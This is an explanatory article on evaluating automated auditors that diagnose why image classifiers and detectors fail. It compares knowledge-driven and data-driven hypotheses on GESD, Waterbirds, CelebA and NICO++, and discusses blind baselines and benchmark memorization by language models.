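Precision@10 was 0.62 with knowledge-driven hypotheses alone, 0.21 with data-driven ones alone, and 0.73 with both. The two branches found patterns that overlapped by only 14%.

Combining the branches could hardly have lowered the score, because this metric does not penalize wrong hypotheses. If the combined system gets the better of the two branches' scores on each slice, the worse scores must average 0.62 + 0.21 − 0.73 = 0.10. About half of the data-driven branch's 0.21 would then duplicate what general knowledge had already found, and the other 0.11 would be new. The combined score matches the one for GESD's 21 detection slices, where a gain of 0.11 equals a little more than two perfectly retrieved slices.

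General knowledge also produced a shorter list. GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses matched the true slices with a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.90. HiBug2, which tags every picture and searches through combinations of tags, produced 3,666 slices with a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.71. An engineer using HiBug2 would have to read about 36 times as many descriptions and would still miss more of the true slices. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged whether hypotheses matched the true slices. It may have scored full sentences in its own style more generously than strings of tags.

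### Why the gap may be misleading

A language model chooses the attributes for the data-driven branch in advance, so the branch does not show what the data could reveal without the proposal prior. If the list for a horse classifier includes coat colour, pose and background, the descriptions will probably not mention a copyright tag in the corner. If one does, the language model may discard the tag as irrelevant, because its prompt includes an instruction to remove keywords unrelated to the attribute. The 0.21 therefore measures one constrained way of using data, and some of it reflects the language model's general knowledge, since the model had to propose "occlusion" before the pictures could supply "by a person".

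The true slices may also favour causes that general knowledge would suggest. Three computer-vision researchers defined them after looking at errors that several models had made, and annotators then spent 1,500 hours checking which objects belonged to each slice. Using real errors is better than inventing causes, but the researchers could only define slices for patterns they recognized. Their list includes blurred faces, partly hidden cars, closed umbrellas and dumpsters mistaken for trucks. None of the 42 slices involves a watermark, a fault in image processing or a difference between the three photo collections.

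A later step in building the benchmark makes this worse. According to the December 2025 version, the team removed noise by replacing every wrong prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer. This also removed any systematic failure that the three researchers had overlooked, so an auditor that would have found such a failure gains no advantage over one that would have overlooked it too.

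General knowledge may also be unusually useful for explaining why object detectors fail. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of slices for different models and found that four object detectors shared 86% of them on average. Four pose-estimation models shared 73%, but three image classifiers shared only 31%. They conclude that detection failures come mostly from the difficulty of the task, while classification failures depend more on the data. The comparison is rough, because the pose models were different sizes of one design and the classifiers had very different training. Still, if most detectors fail on the same things, a language model can learn those things from published work, which is less likely to help it explain the failures of a particular classifier.

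### Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++

Three older benchmarks appear in most papers on this subject. Each contains a misleading correlation that researchers know in advance, and the method has to find the pictures that don't follow it. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) set out the versions that later work has used.

Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of them, so classifiers fail on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The CelebA task is to decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. Almost no men in the training photographs are blond, so classifiers fail on blond men. NICO++ has six classes, such as mammals and waterways, and six contexts: dim lighting, outdoor, grass, rock, autumn and water. Yenamandra and colleagues linked each class to one context, which leaves 30 unusual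 combinations to find. They made three versions, in which the link holds for 75%, 90% or 95% of the pictures.

The table gives Precision@10 for GH-ESD and for ConceptScope, a method that does not use a language model to propose causes.

| Benchmark | Misleading cue | GH-ESD | ConceptScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | Gender | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NICO++, 75% | Context | 0.64 | 0.73 |
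| NICO++, 90% | Context | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| NICO++, 95% | Context | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Background, gender and lighting are all familiar causes, and papers have discussed Waterbirds and CelebA for years, so a language model may have memorized the answers. Memorization may not be necessary, since ChatGPT and the much older GPT-2 both produced useful suggestions for Waterbirds from little more than the class names.

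GH-ESD's prompts also reveal much of the answer. The Waterbirds prompt describes how the dataset's creators cut birds out of photographs and moved them "onto different backgrounds". The NICO++ prompt lists all six contexts, so a language model could name every unusual combination by pairing each context with each class. LADDER, whose prompt avoids such hints, scored lower on all three benchmarks (0.86 on Waterbirds), but its scores are better evidence that a system found something in the data. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that even mentioning a benchmark's name significantly improved models' accuracy on it.

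Zhang and colleagues describe the correlations in Waterbirds and CelebA as relatively simple, and built GESD partly because they considered all three benchmarks too artificial. The CelebA failure may also be going out of date. According to *SpurLens* (2025), older classifiers often got fewer than half of the blond men right, while Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, got more than 96% right without training on the task. In many of the cases where it disagreed with the labels, the hair colour was unclear even to people. Researchers still use both datasets. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) tests a new method on them and notes that CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men.

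The results of *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) show that the weak data-driven branch in the ablation is not a general rule. *ConceptScope* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each picture as a combination of a few recurring visual patterns. For each class, the method hides the part of the picture where a pattern appears, then keeps only that part, to test whether the pattern is needed to recognize the class. If a pattern is not needed but is unusually strong in that class, the method reports it as a possible bias. GPT-4o names the patterns, but the names don't affect which patterns are selected.

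ConceptScope also found less obvious correlations in ordinary datasets. For example, necklaces often appear with mannequins, and ice rinks are linked to New York City. Few auditors would guess the link to New York from the words "ice skating rink". However, ConceptScope examines the training pictures, not a classifier's mistakes, so an engineer would still have to test whether the classifier uses these correlations. It can also find only patterns that CLIP, the model it builds on, already represents. It has an advantage on NICO++ because it searches each class for the cues of the other classes, which is how the benchmark's creators arranged the failures.

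### Naming a cause and retrieving its pictures

Precision@10 measures whether a system retrieves the right pictures, which it can do without naming the cause. FACTS, which Yenamandra and colleagues introduced along with their benchmark versions, sorts pictures into groups without proposing causes in words, but it scores 1.00 on Waterbirds, the same as GH-ESD.

In GH-ESD's detailed results, some hypotheses score highly even though they don't describe the true slice. In one slice, the detector missed people in cars. The best-matching hypothesis, "out of focus person", scored 0.9, probably because people behind car windows often look blurred. An engineer who believed it might buy a better camera. In another slice, a model drew the outline of an aeroplane too large when something was in front of it. The best match, "airplanes with custom paint jobs", also scored 0.9.

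Correct proposals can also lose points. For vases that the detector missed because they held no flowers, GH-ESD proposed "Vase with no flower or plants inside" and scored 0.5. It scored 0.6 for "Closed umbrella", which was also exactly right. GH-ESD scored zero on only one slice, surfboards on land, which a segmentation model missed because it had learned to associate surfboards with water. This is a background failure much like the cow on the beach, so a preference for familiar causes can't explain every GH-ESD miss.

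An experiment with different models supports the same conclusion. On the 95% version of NICO++, the score barely changed across the language models used to propose hypotheses: 0.69 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 with GPT-4o and 0.67 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changing the model that matched pictures to phrases had a much larger effect, raising the score from 0.51 with SigLIP, a fast model similar to CLIP, to 0.71 with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues interpret the first result as evidence that any strong language model has enough knowledge to propose good hypotheses. But the prompt already contained the six contexts, so the language models had little left to discover, and the benchmark mostly tested the search for pictures.

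A benchmark could measure naming separately by having people compare each system's top hypothesis with the true cause, without knowing which system wrote it. The precision and recall figures for the 102 hypotheses are a partial version of this test, although a language model did the judging.

### Scoring an auditor with the data withheld

A blind baseline is the score an auditor gets when the experimenters withhold the pictures, errors and scores, so that it can only guess from the task. Subtracting it from the ordinary score gives the improvement that comes from the data:

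improvement = score with data − blind score

In a hypothetical test, an auditor examines 40 failing classifiers, of which 30 fail from familiar causes and 10 from causes specific to their datasets. The table shows how many causes the auditor names correctly.

| Type of cause | Classifiers | Named blind | Named with data | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 30 | 24 | 27 | 3 |
| Dataset-specific | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
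| All | 40 | 24 | 30 | 6 |

The auditor scores 75% with the data and 60% blind, so the data account for only 15 percentage points. With the data, it named 90% of the stock causes but only 30% of the dataset-specific ones, a difference that a benchmark containing only stock causes would not have shown.

Nobody appears to have published a blind baseline for an auditor on Waterbirds, CelebA or NICO++. GH-ESD's knowledge-driven score of 0.62 on GESD is close to a blind baseline, because the language model proposed its hypotheses without seeing any images, although the system then used images and errors to test them. If 0.62 is treated as the blind score for proposing hypotheses, looking at the data added 0.11.

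Researchers in neighbouring fields do report blind baselines. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) gives agents the data behind published studies and scores how well their hypotheses match the known findings, from 0 to 100. Llama 3 scored 11.5 without the data and between 11.5 and 13.5 with it, depending on the method (excluding one that used feedback from the correct answers). GPT-4 rose from 4.7 to between 13.9 and 16.3. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which has agents reproduce results from astrophysics papers, found that models could recall fewer than 9% of the answers from memory. So blind scores can be low, but they have to be measured for each benchmark. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), seeing the image improved accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points.

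The wording of the blind prompt affects the result. GPT-4o scored 0.0 without data on *DiscoveryBench* because it refused to guess, so it may still have had expectations. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks of pictures and videos, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the visual material. But GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and instructed to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the usual check for blind answers therefore underestimates how many questions a model can answer without the visual material.

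Scrambling the evidence avoids both problems, because the auditor still receives something to examine. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with an agent that explains what the parts of a language model do. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which could recite the published answer to one task when asked directly, although it never mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis. The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones. Performance changed little at first but dropped substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent was therefore using the evidence, even though it had memorized the answer.

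An experimenter could do the same in an audit by shuffling which pictures are marked as errors. The auditor would still see the dataset, and could notice copyright tags or odd backgrounds, but would have no information about when the classifier fails. Comparing the auditor's score with the fully blind score would show how much seeing the pictures helped, and comparing it with the ordinary score would show how much knowing the real errors helped.

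Another approach is to delete the cases that models can solve blind. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23% to 26% of three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them. This is too strict for multiple-choice questions, because three models guessing independently at random among five options would remove about 49% of the questions. Luck matters less when an auditor writes the cause in its own words, so a benchmark limited to causes that no auditor names blind would be a reasonable test of discovery. It would not measure how useful an auditor is in ordinary work, where many causes may be easy to guess.

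### When to start from prior knowledge

A small improvement over the blind baseline is not a reason to distrust the diagnosis. If an auditor guesses "background" and a sound test confirms it, the engineer has learned something true about the classifier. Familiar causes may also be common in practice. Chen and colleagues found that GPT could predict difficult attribute combinations for models other than the bear classifier. On the predicted combinations, a pose-estimation model performed 27.2% below average and an object detector performed 18.0% below average.

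Familiar causes can be worth fixing too. Zhang and colleagues retrained a bicycle detector with extra weight on pictures where a person probably hid part of a bicycle. Its score on a standard detection measure rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle pictures raised it to 28.6. Some of this gain may come from other differences in training, since the learning rate was five times as high.

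Stock causes are also quick to test, because the hypothesis is ready before anyone has examined the data. GH-ESD's matching model takes about ten seconds per 1,000 pictures on one graphics processor, so checking a phrase against 12,000 pictures takes about two minutes. The main drawbacks of a long list are the time an engineer spends reading the results and the false alarms that come with many tests.

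With a fixed testing budget, the next test should go to whichever source is more likely to reveal a new cause of similar importance. Suppose an engineer can run 50 tests. Each of the first 20 stock hypotheses has a 15% chance of revealing a new cause, but later ones mostly repeat earlier ideas and have a 2% chance. Each data-driven hypothesis has a 5% chance. Testing only stock hypotheses would reveal 3.6 causes on average, testing only data-driven ones would reveal 2.5, and testing 20 stock hypotheses before switching to data-driven ones would reveal 4.5. These percentages are invented, but the small overlap between GH-ESD's two branches is a reason to expect a mixture to do better than either source alone.

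The engineer should spend most of the budget on general knowledge when there are few labelled errors, when nobody has yet checked the obvious causes, or when different models tend to fail at the task in the same way, as in object detection. The engineer should spend more of it on the data when the obvious causes leave many errors unexplained, when the pictures come from several sources, or when accuracy falls at a new site for no clear reason, as it did with the pneumonia classifier. In those cases the engineer should also avoid a data-driven method that begins with a language model's list of attributes, since that list may omit the cause.
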